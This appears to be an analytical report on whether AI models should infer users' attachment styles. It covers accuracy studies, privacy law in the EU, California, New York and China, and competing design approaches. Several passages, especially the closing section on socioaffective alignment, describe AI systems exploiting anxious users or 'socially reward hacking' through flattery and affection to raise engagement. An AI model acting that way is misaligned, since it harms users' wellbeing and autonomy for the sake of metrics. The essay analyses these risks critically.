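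The test passages were also long, with at least 150 words of the patient's speech in each. In earlier trials, where the models judged every remark separately, even very short ones, accuracy stayed below 50%. The ChatGPT messages that Wang and colleagues analysed were far shorter than the test passages, and were mostly about homework or information rather than the painful things a patient talks about in an hour of therapy.

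Accuracy was much higher in *Machine Love* (2023), where a language model inferred the attachment styles of partners in simulated relationships with 87% accuracy and made no errors when it was at least 95% confident. Simulated partners probably display their assigned styles more plainly than real ones do. The paper recommends waiting for high confidence before classifying anyone, which is sensible only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT's confidence in its personality judgements was a poor guide to their accuracy.

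Far more research has tried to infer the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality, than attachment style. One of these traits, neuroticism, is a tendency towards stress and negative emotion that overlaps with attachment anxiety. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Across 518 people, no model's estimate of any trait correlated with the person's questionnaire score above .25. Some of the disagreement may be due to the questionnaire, which had just two items per trait. One model gave nearly the same scores on every run, which could easily mislead a developer who takes consistency for accuracy.

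Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, in which models such as ChatGPT and Claude scored people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as judgements by people who know someone usually do, or better. In a University of Michigan release on the study, one of the researchers says that AI "can reliably uncover personality traits from everyday language". But the participants were speaking freely about their lives, which is very different from telling ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph.

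Accuracy seems to depend heavily on what the person has been asked. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short chats with a model, each built around a question meant to reveal a trait, such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The correlations with a questionnaire ranged from .38 to .58. Chawota (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found that prompts designed to draw out a trait worked better than generic ones, because people then revealed more relevant information. An assistant could raise its accuracy by asking such questions, but it would then be interviewing the user about their personality, and offering them the questionnaire would be simpler.

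The table applies the earlier calculation to these correlations. In each case, the system flags the fifth of people with the highest estimated scores to try to find the fifth with the highest questionnaire scores.

| Basis for the guess | Trait | Correlation | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, best result (Zhu and colleagues) | Conscientiousness | .25 | 31% |
| Emotional words to ChatGPT (Wang and colleagues) | Attachment anxiety | .31 | 34% |
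| Guided chats (Matšenas and colleagues) | Neuroticism | .44 | 40% |
| Guided chats, best result (Matšenas and colleagues) | Extraversion | .58 | 48% |
| The attachment questionnaire itself, a year or more earlier | Attachment | .72 | 58% |

The last row uses the average correlation between parents' attachment scores taken a year or more apart in Jones and colleagues' study of families. Even with a questionnaire, only 58% of the people flagged would be flagged again after that time, because people change and every measurement contains error. A system would need a correlation of about .94 for 80% of its flags to be correct, and no attachment measure correlates that highly even with itself over that time.

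Many of these tests used small or older models, and today's best models may infer more from the same text. But if an avoidant person asks only about crude mortality rates, the text contains very little evidence of their attachment style.

### The case for inferring the trait

People often adjust to each other's insecurities. A good friend learns who needs a quick answer to a worried message and who would rather not discuss it. Therapists make these adjustments deliberately, and Bredgaard and colleagues argue that an automatic method of assessing attachment would let many more of them do so, since expert coding takes too long for ordinary practice. On this view, an assistant that ignores attachment style is less considerate than a friend, and its users are worse off.

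Choosing to give every user the same level of warmth may not be neutral. A company that does this will probably pick the level that pleases the average user. If anxious users trust the assistant more and become more attached to it, they bear more of the risk. A company that could have identified these users but did not try would still be responsible for what happened to them.

This second argument is strong, but it doesn't show that assistants need to infer attachment style. Wang and colleagues regard anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group, and suggest that assistants set boundaries when a conversation turns emotional, encourage contact with other people and put honesty before agreement. For avoidant people, they suggest explaining the reasoning behind an answer and citing sources that users can check. An assistant could do all of this for everyone. Inference would be necessary only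 if what protects one group harms another, and no study of assistants has yet found this to be true of warmth.

The comparison with friends also has limits. A friend's impression of someone shows in the friend's behavior, so the person can object, and it normally stays within the friendship. A therapist's patient has come for that kind of attention, and the therapist owes them confidentiality. A company can store its impression of a user, apply it in every later conversation and combine it with purchase records, all without the user noticing.

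Still, an assistant has to infer some things about its users. If someone writes that they miss an ex and can't sleep, any decent reply takes their sadness into account, and few people would call that profiling. The objection is to inferring a lasting trait from what the person has just said and storing it for later use.

### The case against

Users would not know that they were disclosing their attachment style. Most privacy tools look for names, addresses and other facts that people state outright, and some now help users remove these from a message before sending it. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't hide a trait that shows in how someone writes, since people cannot redact their own style. Someone who pastes in an essay for correction has agreed to have it read, but not to have their fear of abandonment assessed.

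If the detector is poor, the company treats many people according to a trait they don't have. A more accurate detector makes fewer such errors, but the company then knows something intimate that users never chose to tell it.

Labels can also carry stigma. Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, warn that models built around particular diagnoses may label people too early and reinforce stigma. They instead developed a model that estimates how much support a person needs. Attachment style is an ordinary difference between people, not a diagnosis, but "anxious" and "avoidant" can sound like criticism to people who don't know the theory, and an employer or ex-partner who saw the label might take it that way.

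The most serious objection is that companies could exploit users' attachment styles for money. Wang and colleagues imagine an assistant that imposes a message limit or a paywall just when it detects that a user needs reassurance. They compare this with platforms that use people's self-consciousness to sell fitness and beauty products. No one has shown that an assistant does this, but commercial interest in the trait is plausible. Many companion apps already depend on users becoming attached to them. In *My tweets bring all the traits to the yard*, Karanatsiou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2020) predicted attachment scores from 350,000 tweets by 243 consenting participants. They listed customer segmentation and digital advertising among the possible applications of such profiles.

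A company could exploit anxious users without anyone intending it. Suppose it trains its system to make users return and gives the system access to an attachment score. If anxious users come back more often after affectionate replies, the training will favour giving them affectionate replies. Nobody would need to write this plan down, so someone reading the system's instructions wouldn't find it.

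### Four possible remedies

Asking for consent prevents users from being profiled in secret, but anxious users may be the least careful about agreeing, since they tend to trust the assistant more. Consent also makes much of the inference unnecessary. A user willing to be assessed could answer 12 questions in a few minutes, and the result would be more accurate than a guess from their messages.

Disclosure is a smaller burden on the company. Wang and colleagues propose a clearly visible notice in the main interface, rather than a clause in the terms of service. Journalists and regulators would then know where to look. The notice may do little for individual users, because knowing about the inference doesn't stop it, and other assistants may make the same inference. It might also make people guarded in the conversations where they most need to speak freely.

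They would also give users a dashboard where they could see the label and the evidence for it, and contest it. But people may not recognise a wrong label. In Matšenas and colleagues' study, participants rated the profiles from their chats and from a questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two profiles agreed only moderately. With 33 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Still, a description of one's personality often sounds right, and users who find the label plausible won't contest it. Showing the label could also do harm. An anxious user who reads that they seem afraid of rejection may ask about it repeatedly. A button to delete the label without giving a reason would be more useful than a procedure for proving it wrong.

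A ban on commercial use of the label is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on the user noticing something, and it would work whether or not the label was accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators explore a ban on using it for engagement optimisation and pressure to buy. The line would be hard to draw, because a paid assistant that makes people feel better earns money by doing so. A workable ban would therefore have to name particular uses, such as prices, message limits, advertising, notifications and the training signal that rewards return visits. Outsiders can't see most of these, so someone would also need the power to inspect the company's systems.

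### The European Union

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers more than information that explicitly identifies people, which Wang and colleagues describe as its main focus. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that this includes opinions and assessments. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their behaviour, interests and health. An attachment score linked to a user's account would therefore be personal data, and generating it automatically would be profiling, even if the score were wrong.

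The company would therefore need a legal basis for producing the score and would have to tell users why it produced it. Users could ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many cases, object. If the company used the score for direct marketing, it would have to stop that use when a user objected, without any weighing of interests. European law already provides several of the remedies in the previous section, at least where a company stores an explicit score. They are harder to apply if a model adapts within a conversation without recording a label, because there is nothing obvious to hand over or correct.

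Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only when they have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of service might qualify, but a slightly warmer tone probably would not.

Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include health data. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process these. Attachment style isn't on the list, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category if sensitive information can be deduced from them. In a case about Meta the following year, it added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. These rules probably don't cover a bare score for attachment avoidance, but they probably do cover a score that a company uses to predict depression. The Court hasn't decided how the rules apply to attachment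 style, so a cautious company would ask for explicit consent.

The EU's AI Act adds bans that have applied since February 2025. One covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability must stem from "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", so the ban would cover the paywall example only if the user's fear of rejection were part of a disorder serious enough to count as a disability. Another ban, on manipulative or deceptive techniques, fits the example better because it doesn't require a particular kind of vulnerability. But it too requires significant harm, which would be hard to prove for someone who bought a subscription while lonely.

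The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't apply to text. They cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans exclude a person's written words from this definition but include their typing rhythm. Voice is also biometric data, so the rules would cover an assistant that inferred distress from someone's tone. Employers and schools may not use such systems except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere the organisation using one must tell people it is in use. Attachment style is a lasting trait, not an emotion, so even a voice system that estimated it might fall outside these rules if it didn't infer feelings along the way.

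European law gives people considerable rights over a stored attachment score but much less protection against an assistant that exploits the same trait without recording it.

### California and New York

American companion-chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide risk and with users who mistake software for a person. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the definition includes the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions and has several exemptions. An assistant that remembers its users and talks to them about their lives could qualify even if its maker doesn't call it a companion.

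Operators must have a protocol for suicidal content, and must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. From July 2027 they must also report each year on how they "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation, without including anything that identifies users. People harmed by a violation can sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls the law the first of its kind with protections tailored to minors, who must be reminded at least every three hours to take a break. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists a bill to amend these duties that was still in committee in July 2026.

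New York's law, passed as part of S-3008C, took effect in November 2025. It too requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a notice, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one, that the user is not talking to a human. It defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, keeps up a dialogue on personal matters and asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". An assistant that discusses feelings only when the user brings them up may therefore fall outside this definition.

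Neither law mentions attachment style or requires operators to look for emotional dependence. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, comes closer. It counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone, and lists "psychological trends" among the things such a profile may reflect. Californians can ask larger businesses what they have inferred and have it deleted. A company with an attachment score for a user in California would probably have to show it on request, but would not have needed permission to create it.

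### China

China has gone furthest in regulating users' emotional bonds with AI. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 8 prohibits providers from indulging users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer, according to a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text (City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to create dependence, control users' psychology or replace social contact. These rules target flattery and relationship-seeking, and do not rule out kind wording.

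The Measures cover services that imitate human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude work assistants, customer service and general question-answering, unless these offer such interaction. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that much would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording is narrower, but it is still unclear whether it covers general-purpose assistants, since some people may use them only for work while others confide in them every night.

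Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's (2025) consultation draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, would have explicitly required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product while protecting their privacy, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The final text omits this wording. Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy, and Article 18 requires a pop-up reminder that the content comes from AI when a provider discovers signs of excessive dependence.

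The Measures still seem to require some detection of dependence, though they no longer demand an assessment of every user and don't require providers to infer attachment style. Article 10 also requires providers to be able to warn of dependence, which they can't do without a means of noticing it. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it had discovered nothing because it never looked.

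Another reminder, shown after every two hours of continuous use, needs no assessment because a clock can trigger it. Latham & Watkins list it among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.

The Measures also bar providers from sharing conversations with third parties without clear consent or a legal basis, and require separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed, but authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

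Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the two American laws. According to Xin, American law lets adults decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable within the relationship and protects them more actively. The contrast is broadly fair, but stronger legal duties to protect people from their own attachment reduce privacy, because providers have to watch users more closely to fulfill them.

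### When protection depends on detection

The conflict is clearest with suicide risk. To respond to users who mention killing themselves, a provider has to check everyone's messages. In Europe, flagging someone as possibly suicidal creates health data. The GDPR has an exception for protecting a person's life, but only if the person is incapable of consenting, and chatbot users usually can consent. Routine screening therefore needs explicit consent or a specific law that permits it. California and New York require providers to detect suicide risk and don't have to resolve that legal question.

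Dependence is harder to detect because it seldom shows in a single message. A provider would have to track how often and at what hours someone returns, and whether they mention giving up friends or failing to cut down their use. This is profiling under the GDPR, whatever its purpose. A company would need the same records to deepen an unhealthy bond, so a law that requires providers to gather them has to restrict their other uses. China's rules on third parties and training data restrict some of these uses, but they don't clearly stop a provider from using its own findings to decide when to offer an upgrade.

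Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and would also protect people based on their mental state. The Measures single out minors and the elderly, whom a provider can identify from a date of birth. To learn users' mental state, a provider would have to ask for their medical history or draw inferences from their conversations, which is a much greater intrusion for the many users who turn out not to be vulnerable.

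The amount of watching depends on what the provider is trying to notice:

| What the provider notices | Where the law expects it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Long continuous use | China and New York; California for minors | A clock |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | China, California and New York | Checking every message |
| Excessive dependence | China | Following a person's use and moods over time |
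| Attachment style | Nowhere | Estimating a lasting trait from messages |

None of these laws requires a provider to know anyone's attachment style, even to prevent dependence. A securely attached person can become dependent on an assistant after a bereavement, and an anxious person may never become dependent. A provider that looked for attachment anxiety rather than dependence itself would monitor many people who were not dependent and miss some who were, and in Europe it would still have to justify the profile.

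## Inferred tailoring, user settings or one policy for everyone

Even if a company could estimate attachment style accurately and lawfully, it would still have to decide how its assistant should treat each kind of user. With inferred tailoring, the assistant adjusts its manner to a guess about the user's attachment style. Three other approaches don't need this estimate. With user settings, people choose how warm they want the assistant to be. With one fixed style, the assistant has the same manner with everyone all the time. With behaviour-triggered responses, the same rules apply to everyone, but some take effect only when something happens in the conversation, such as a repeated question.

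Suppose two people each get a late-afternoon message from their manager that says only "Let's talk tomorrow." The anxious one asks an assistant whether she is about to be fired, and asks again at midnight. The avoidant one asks how much notice an employer has to give, but doesn't mention that he is frightened or that he hasn't told his wife.

| Design | What the anxious user gets | What the avoidant user gets |
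|---|---|---|
| Inferred tailoring | More comfort or firmer limits, depending on whose advice the developer follows | A cooler tone or a fuller explanation, if the system recognises him as avoidant |
| User settings | The level of warmth she chose, perhaps months ago | The level of warmth he chose, with a full answer about notice periods |
| One fixed style | The same kind reply at five o'clock and at midnight | A kind, full answer about notice periods |
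| Behaviour-triggered responses | A kind, honest reply at first, and at midnight a reminder that nothing has changed since | A kind, full answer, because nothing in his message triggers a rule |

### Conflicting advice on how to tailor

Researchers who recommend adjusting to attachment style disagree about how to do it. Neuroscience News's *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* reprints a Waseda University release about Yang and Oshio's questionnaire on attachment to AI. The release suggests that therapy apps and chatbots for lonely people could reply with more empathy to users high in attachment anxiety and keep a "respectful distance" from avoidant ones. Wang and colleagues at the University of Washington give nearly the opposite advice for anxious users. Arriaga and colleagues, who developed the Attachment Security Enhancement Model for couples, recommend changing the approach over time.

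| Source | Anxious people | Avoidant people |
|---|---|---|
| Waseda release | More empathetic replies | Respectful distance |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundaries, encouragement to turn to other people, honesty over affirmation | Explanations, steps to learn from and sources to check |
| Attachment Security Enhancement Model | Safety first, then independence | Less pressure first, then closeness |

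For anxious users, the Waseda advice mostly caters to what they want, while the Washington advice mostly protects their welfare. The woman with the worrying message wants comfort, which more empathy would give her. Wang and colleagues are concerned about what happens if she trusts the assistant too much or keeps turning to it instead of to people.

A single reply can combine the two approaches, though. Wang and colleagues want assistants to keep validating users' feelings while steering them towards people who can fully return their affection. An assistant can tell her that an evening of waiting is hard and still admit that it doesn't know what her manager wants. The approaches conflict more when she returns at midnight, because more empathy could mean comforting her again, while a boundary would mean closing the subject.

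The contrast between preference and welfare fits the advice for avoidant users less well, because they are likely to prefer both distance and teaching. Wang and colleagues advise designers to build on these users' wish for autonomy instead of trying to raise their trust. They expect this to help with the smaller gains in confidence that avoidant users reported from using ChatGPT. But an assistant that teaches a man to handle everything alone may also make it easier for him not to tell his wife. Under the couples model, the assistant would eventually encourage him to rely on her.

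The Waseda advice also depends on which kind of avoidance the system measures. If someone answers on Yang and Oshio's questionnaire that they would rather keep AI at a distance, the assistant can respect that stated wish. A system that infers avoidance from how someone talks about a partner has no such statement, and the two kinds of avoidance were unrelated in Yang and Oshio's sample.

Neither group tested its advice on users, so a developer who wanted to tailor warmth would first have to choose whether each attachment style should get more or less of it. If that choice were wrong, detecting users' styles perfectly would only make the assistant apply it more consistently.

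### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the developer has chosen an adjustment for anxious users, and that it does help them. Let p be the share of flagged users whom the system has labelled correctly, G the gain to each of them, and H the harm to each person it has flagged by mistake. Compared with leaving everyone on the default, the average effect on a flagged user is

pG − (1 − p)H

Tailoring breaks even when G/H = (1 − p)/p, where G is the gain from a correct adjustment, H is the harm from a wrong one, and p is the share of flagged users who are labeled correctly. The best language marker in Wang and colleagues' data would label about one in three flagged users correctly, so G would have to be about twice H. The table shows the total effect on 100 flagged users if each correct adjustment is worth 1 point.

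| Correct labels | Gain needed, as a multiple of the harm | Harm of 0.25 | Harm of 0.5 | Harm of 1 | Harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | +6 | −13 | −50 | −125 |
| 33% | 2.0 | +17 | 0 | −33 | −100 |
| 50% | 1.0 | +38 | +25 | 0 | −50 |
| 58% | 0.7 | +48 | +37 | +16 | −26 |
| 80% | 0.25 | +75 | +70 | +60 | +40 |

A developer using an attachment questionnaire that the user filled in a year earlier could expect roughly the accuracy in the 58% row. Even with that questionnaire, tailoring would do more harm than good if a wrong adjustment did twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

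In this table, tailoring looks better when the harm is small, but so does making the same adjustment for everyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are highly anxious, and that the system flags 200 people, 67 of them correctly. The total effect of tailoring is then 67G − 133H. Adjusting for all 1,000 users has an effect of 200G − 800H, which is better once G is more than about five times H. Tailoring is therefore the best choice only when the gain is between about two and five times the harm. If the gain is smaller than that, the developer should leave everyone on the default, and if it is larger, everyone should get the adjustment.

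Many of the suggested adjustments probably shouldn't depend on a guess about someone's attachment style. Citing a source or encouraging someone to call a friend does little harm if they didn't need it, so an assistant could do these things for everyone. But withholding comfort from someone who needs it could do real harm, so an assistant shouldn't do it on a guess.

Better detection widens the range. At 58% accuracy, tailoring is best when the gain is between 0.7 and 8.5 times the harm. For avoidance, where the ChatGPT study found no reliable marker, the range disappears. A system that flagged 200 people at random would be right in 40 cases and wrong in 160, so the gain would have to be four times the harm to break even. At that ratio, adjusting the assistant for everyone would work just as well.

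Profiling may harm people the system never flags, because it has to analyse their messages too. If a wrong adjustment does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, the 1,000 users gain about 34 points in total from tailoring. An average loss of 0.034 points per user, from lost privacy or being more guarded in conversation, would cancel out that gain.

No study has measured G or H for an assistant's warmth, and G could be negative. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra warmth makes an assistant less accurate, so users who receive it could end up worse off even if they were labelled correctly.

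### Age prediction as a precedent

ChatGPT already infers one personal characteristic from behaviour and changes its replies accordingly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and what age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about as a signal. Flagged accounts get extra safeguards against content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay.

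OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect and gives users ways to challenge them. When a new prediction moves someone out of the adult version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Users can see their age category in the settings and correct it with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days. Once they have verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. People can also object by email. A company that inferred attachment style could copy much of this, which would leave its users better informed than if it adjusted the assistant silently.

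A user can prove their age with an identity document, but someone who disputed an attachment-style label could offer only another questionnaire. Age prediction can also overrule a date of birth that the user has given. That may be reasonable when a teenager has a motive to lie, but overruling someone's account of their own feelings would be much harder to justify.

When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it can also take the cautious option of applying its teenage safeguards. An adult flagged by mistake loses access to some content until they verify their age. Attachment style has no equally clear cautious option. Giving an anxious user more comfort could feed their reassurance-seeking, while giving them less could feel like rejection.

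Companies also have a firmer basis for deciding what teenagers need. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes separate principles for users under 18, based on developmental science and advice from experts such as the American Psychological Association. The principles include encouraging offline relationships and putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. Proposals for anxious users conflict with one another, so nobody could yet write comparable principles for attachment styles with much confidence.

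### Letting users choose

A setting lets users state what they want, which avoids guesswork. OpenAI added a warmth setting to ChatGPT in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of its GPT-5.2 model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can choose More, Default or Less, and that the choice applies to current and future chats. Enthusiasm and emojis have separate settings.

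As described, "Less" suits avoidant users well because it makes the tone more emotionally neutral but keeps answers the same length and just as complete. They can avoid displays of feeling without giving up practical help. That matters if, as in Girme and colleagues' studies of couples, avoidant people do worse with moderate practical support than with plenty of it. Someone who simply dislikes chattiness can choose the same setting without anyone labelling them avoidant.

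The "More" setting is less clearly limited to warmth. OpenAI's example is job interview advice that begins "You've got this", while the neutral version goes straight to research and practice. The phrase is friendly, but it also reassures the user about something the assistant can't know. If the setting has the same effect when someone asks whether a partner still loves them, an anxious user who asked for a kinder tone could also get more unfounded reassurance.

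Choosing "More" should not turn ChatGPT into a romantic partner, because a setting can change the tone only within limits that apply to everyone. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public set of rules for how its models should behave. In a copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN, the company commits to not letting personalization in ChatGPT override the document's higher-level principles.

A setting's main weakness is that it records what a person prefers, which may not be what is good for them. An anxious user may choose more warmth because it soothes her, and the assistant will then soothe her each time she asks. Preferences also change with experience. In the four-week steering trial, much of the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking assistant wore off. Someone who chose that style in the first week might keep it long after most of its appeal had faded because they never went back to change the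 setting.

A setting could cover behaviour as well as tone. On a calm day, a user could ask the assistant to point out when she repeats a question, or to refuse to analyse her partner's messages after ten at night. She would then be choosing for herself the kind of boundary that Wang and colleagues recommend. This wouldn't always work. Hailey, the patient in Armstrong's case report, asked for blunter answers and still kept seeking reassurance, although a request for blunter answers doesn't limit how many the assistant gives.

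A man who avoids his own feelings may be the least likely to choose a setting that draws attention to them. He might select "Less" and be satisfied with the tone, but his satisfaction wouldn't show whether he has talked to his wife.

### One style and its limits

A developer can also choose one manner for everyone. OpenAI's essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, for example, describes the aim of a default personality that is warm without trying to form emotional bonds.

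In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) turned part of this aim into rules by adding a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. The section forbids any kind of relationship that undermines a user's ability or desire to connect with other people, and it says the assistant may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness". It has root-level authority, OpenAI's term for rules that neither users nor the developers who build on its models can override.

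The examples distinguish warmth from relationship-seeking. When a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the acceptable reply expresses sympathy, offers to talk and asks what would help most. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. When a user is thinking of cutting off all their friends, the acceptable reply takes the frustration seriously and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel, while the unacceptable one encourages them to rely on the assistant instead.

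These limits should suit both attachment styles. They keep the assistant from pushing an avoidant user towards intimacy, which is most likely to bother him, and from offering an anxious user a bond it can't return. Under the section on mental health, the assistant should also acknowledge feelings and avoid "unrealistic reassurances", although users can override that part.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including care and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar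 in philosophy and practice.

The new version also explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. That could mean remembering that someone likes short answers, but a developer could also read it as permission to adjust to a user's emotional needs. As assistants remember more, the distinction between a remembered preference and an inferred trait will become more important.

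With a single style for everyone, users know what to expect and don't have to disclose private information. This approach fails when the same reply has different effects at different times. A kind answer may be just what an anxious user needs at five o'clock, but by midnight the same answer has become part of a loop of seeking reassurance.

A company's single style also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and a February update that made it more measured. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an October 2026 update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, so how much flattery people got depended partly on what they paid. A sudden change of tone could be hard on someone who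 watches for signs of rejection, though no study covered here has tested this.

### Rules that respond to what happens

Behaviour-triggered responses keep the same limits for everyone but let the assistant react to what happens in a conversation. OpenAI already does this for acute distress, regardless of the user's personality. In 2025 it began sending parts of conversations that showed signs of such distress to models better able to handle them, and in October it trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise those signs more accurately.

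OpenAI has extended the approach to emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. ChatGPT should respond by encouraging users to connect with other people and seek professional help. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

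OpenAI reported that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards after its October update. This is encouraging, but the improvement in everyday use is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

The same approach could cover smaller problems that matter to anxious and avoidant users. The rules below are invented, and the assistant would need to allow for an exception to each.

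| What happens | What the assistant does | When this would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats a question without new facts | Says kindly that the answer is the same, and suggests a pause | The first answer was confusing |
| The user asks what someone else is feeling | Admits that it can't know, and suggests asking that person | Asking could be dangerous, for example with a violent partner |
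| The user mentions seeing friends less in order to chat | Acknowledges the comfort, and encourages one small step towards a friend | The friends were cruel |
| The user wants to end a relationship after one bad evening | Helps with the message, and asks once whether they have talked | The user has been thinking about it for months |

The break-even formula applies here too, because a rule can misfire. But these mistakes are easier to correct than a wrong label. If the assistant points out a repeated question and the user replies that the meeting has moved to nine o'clock, the assistant can answer the new question. A wrong attachment label could shape hundreds of replies before the user noticed.

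Rules of this kind also work when a person changes over time. A rule about repetition would have applied during Hailey's breakup but not in her calmer periods. It would also help a securely attached person in an unusually bad week, whom a detector of attachment anxiety should not flag.

To recognise the midnight question in a new chat, the assistant would have to remember the afternoon's conversation. This reduces privacy somewhat, but a note that someone asked about a meeting can expire the next day, while an inference that someone fears rejection is useful to a company only if the company keeps it. People who turn memory off would lose some of the protection.

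The avoidant user gets the least from this design. He asks one sensible question about notice periods and leaves. Any rule sensitive enough to identify him would also make the assistant interrupt many people who only wanted to know about notice periods.

### When the assistant changes what people want

All four designs have to choose between giving people what they want now and what will be good for them later. That choice is harder if talking to the assistant changes what they want. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its lead author, Hannah Rose Kirk, also led the steering trial.

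In AI research, alignment means making a system act in line with people's goals or values. Developers usually treat those goals as fixed and use people's feedback to check whether the system is meeting them. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI can change both the goals and the feedback. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence.

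For example, a woman who talks to an agreeable assistant every night for months may come to want a listener who never objects, and to rate agreeable replies as more helpful than she once would have. The company would then see an increasingly satisfied user in its data, even if she was seeing her friends less and trusting her own judgement less.

Kirk and colleagues call one form of this problem social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to make more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system uses flattery, affection or other social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to notice than deliberate manipulation.

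Their account gives a reason to be wary of inferred tailoring even when it is accurate. They argue that people are more likely to feel they have a relationship with an AI when it seems irreplaceable, when each conversation builds on earlier ones, and when each side's behaviour affects the other. Personalization strengthens these impressions. An assistant that has learned how to soothe one anxious user would be harder for her to leave than one that treats everyone alike, so tailoring could deepen the dependence it was meant to prevent.

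Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, which they connect to the basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. One is between a person's present comfort and future growth. The woman wants an answer at midnight, but she may gain more from finding out that she can sleep without one. They suggest an assistant could add some friction so people don't lose their abilities.

The autonomy dilemma is how to help someone decide without deciding for them. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so an assistant that has won an anxious user's trust needs to be especially careful about telling her to leave her job or her partner. The relatedness dilemma is how to value the comfort an AI gives while protecting bonds with other people. It applies most clearly to the avoidant man who hasn't told his wife.

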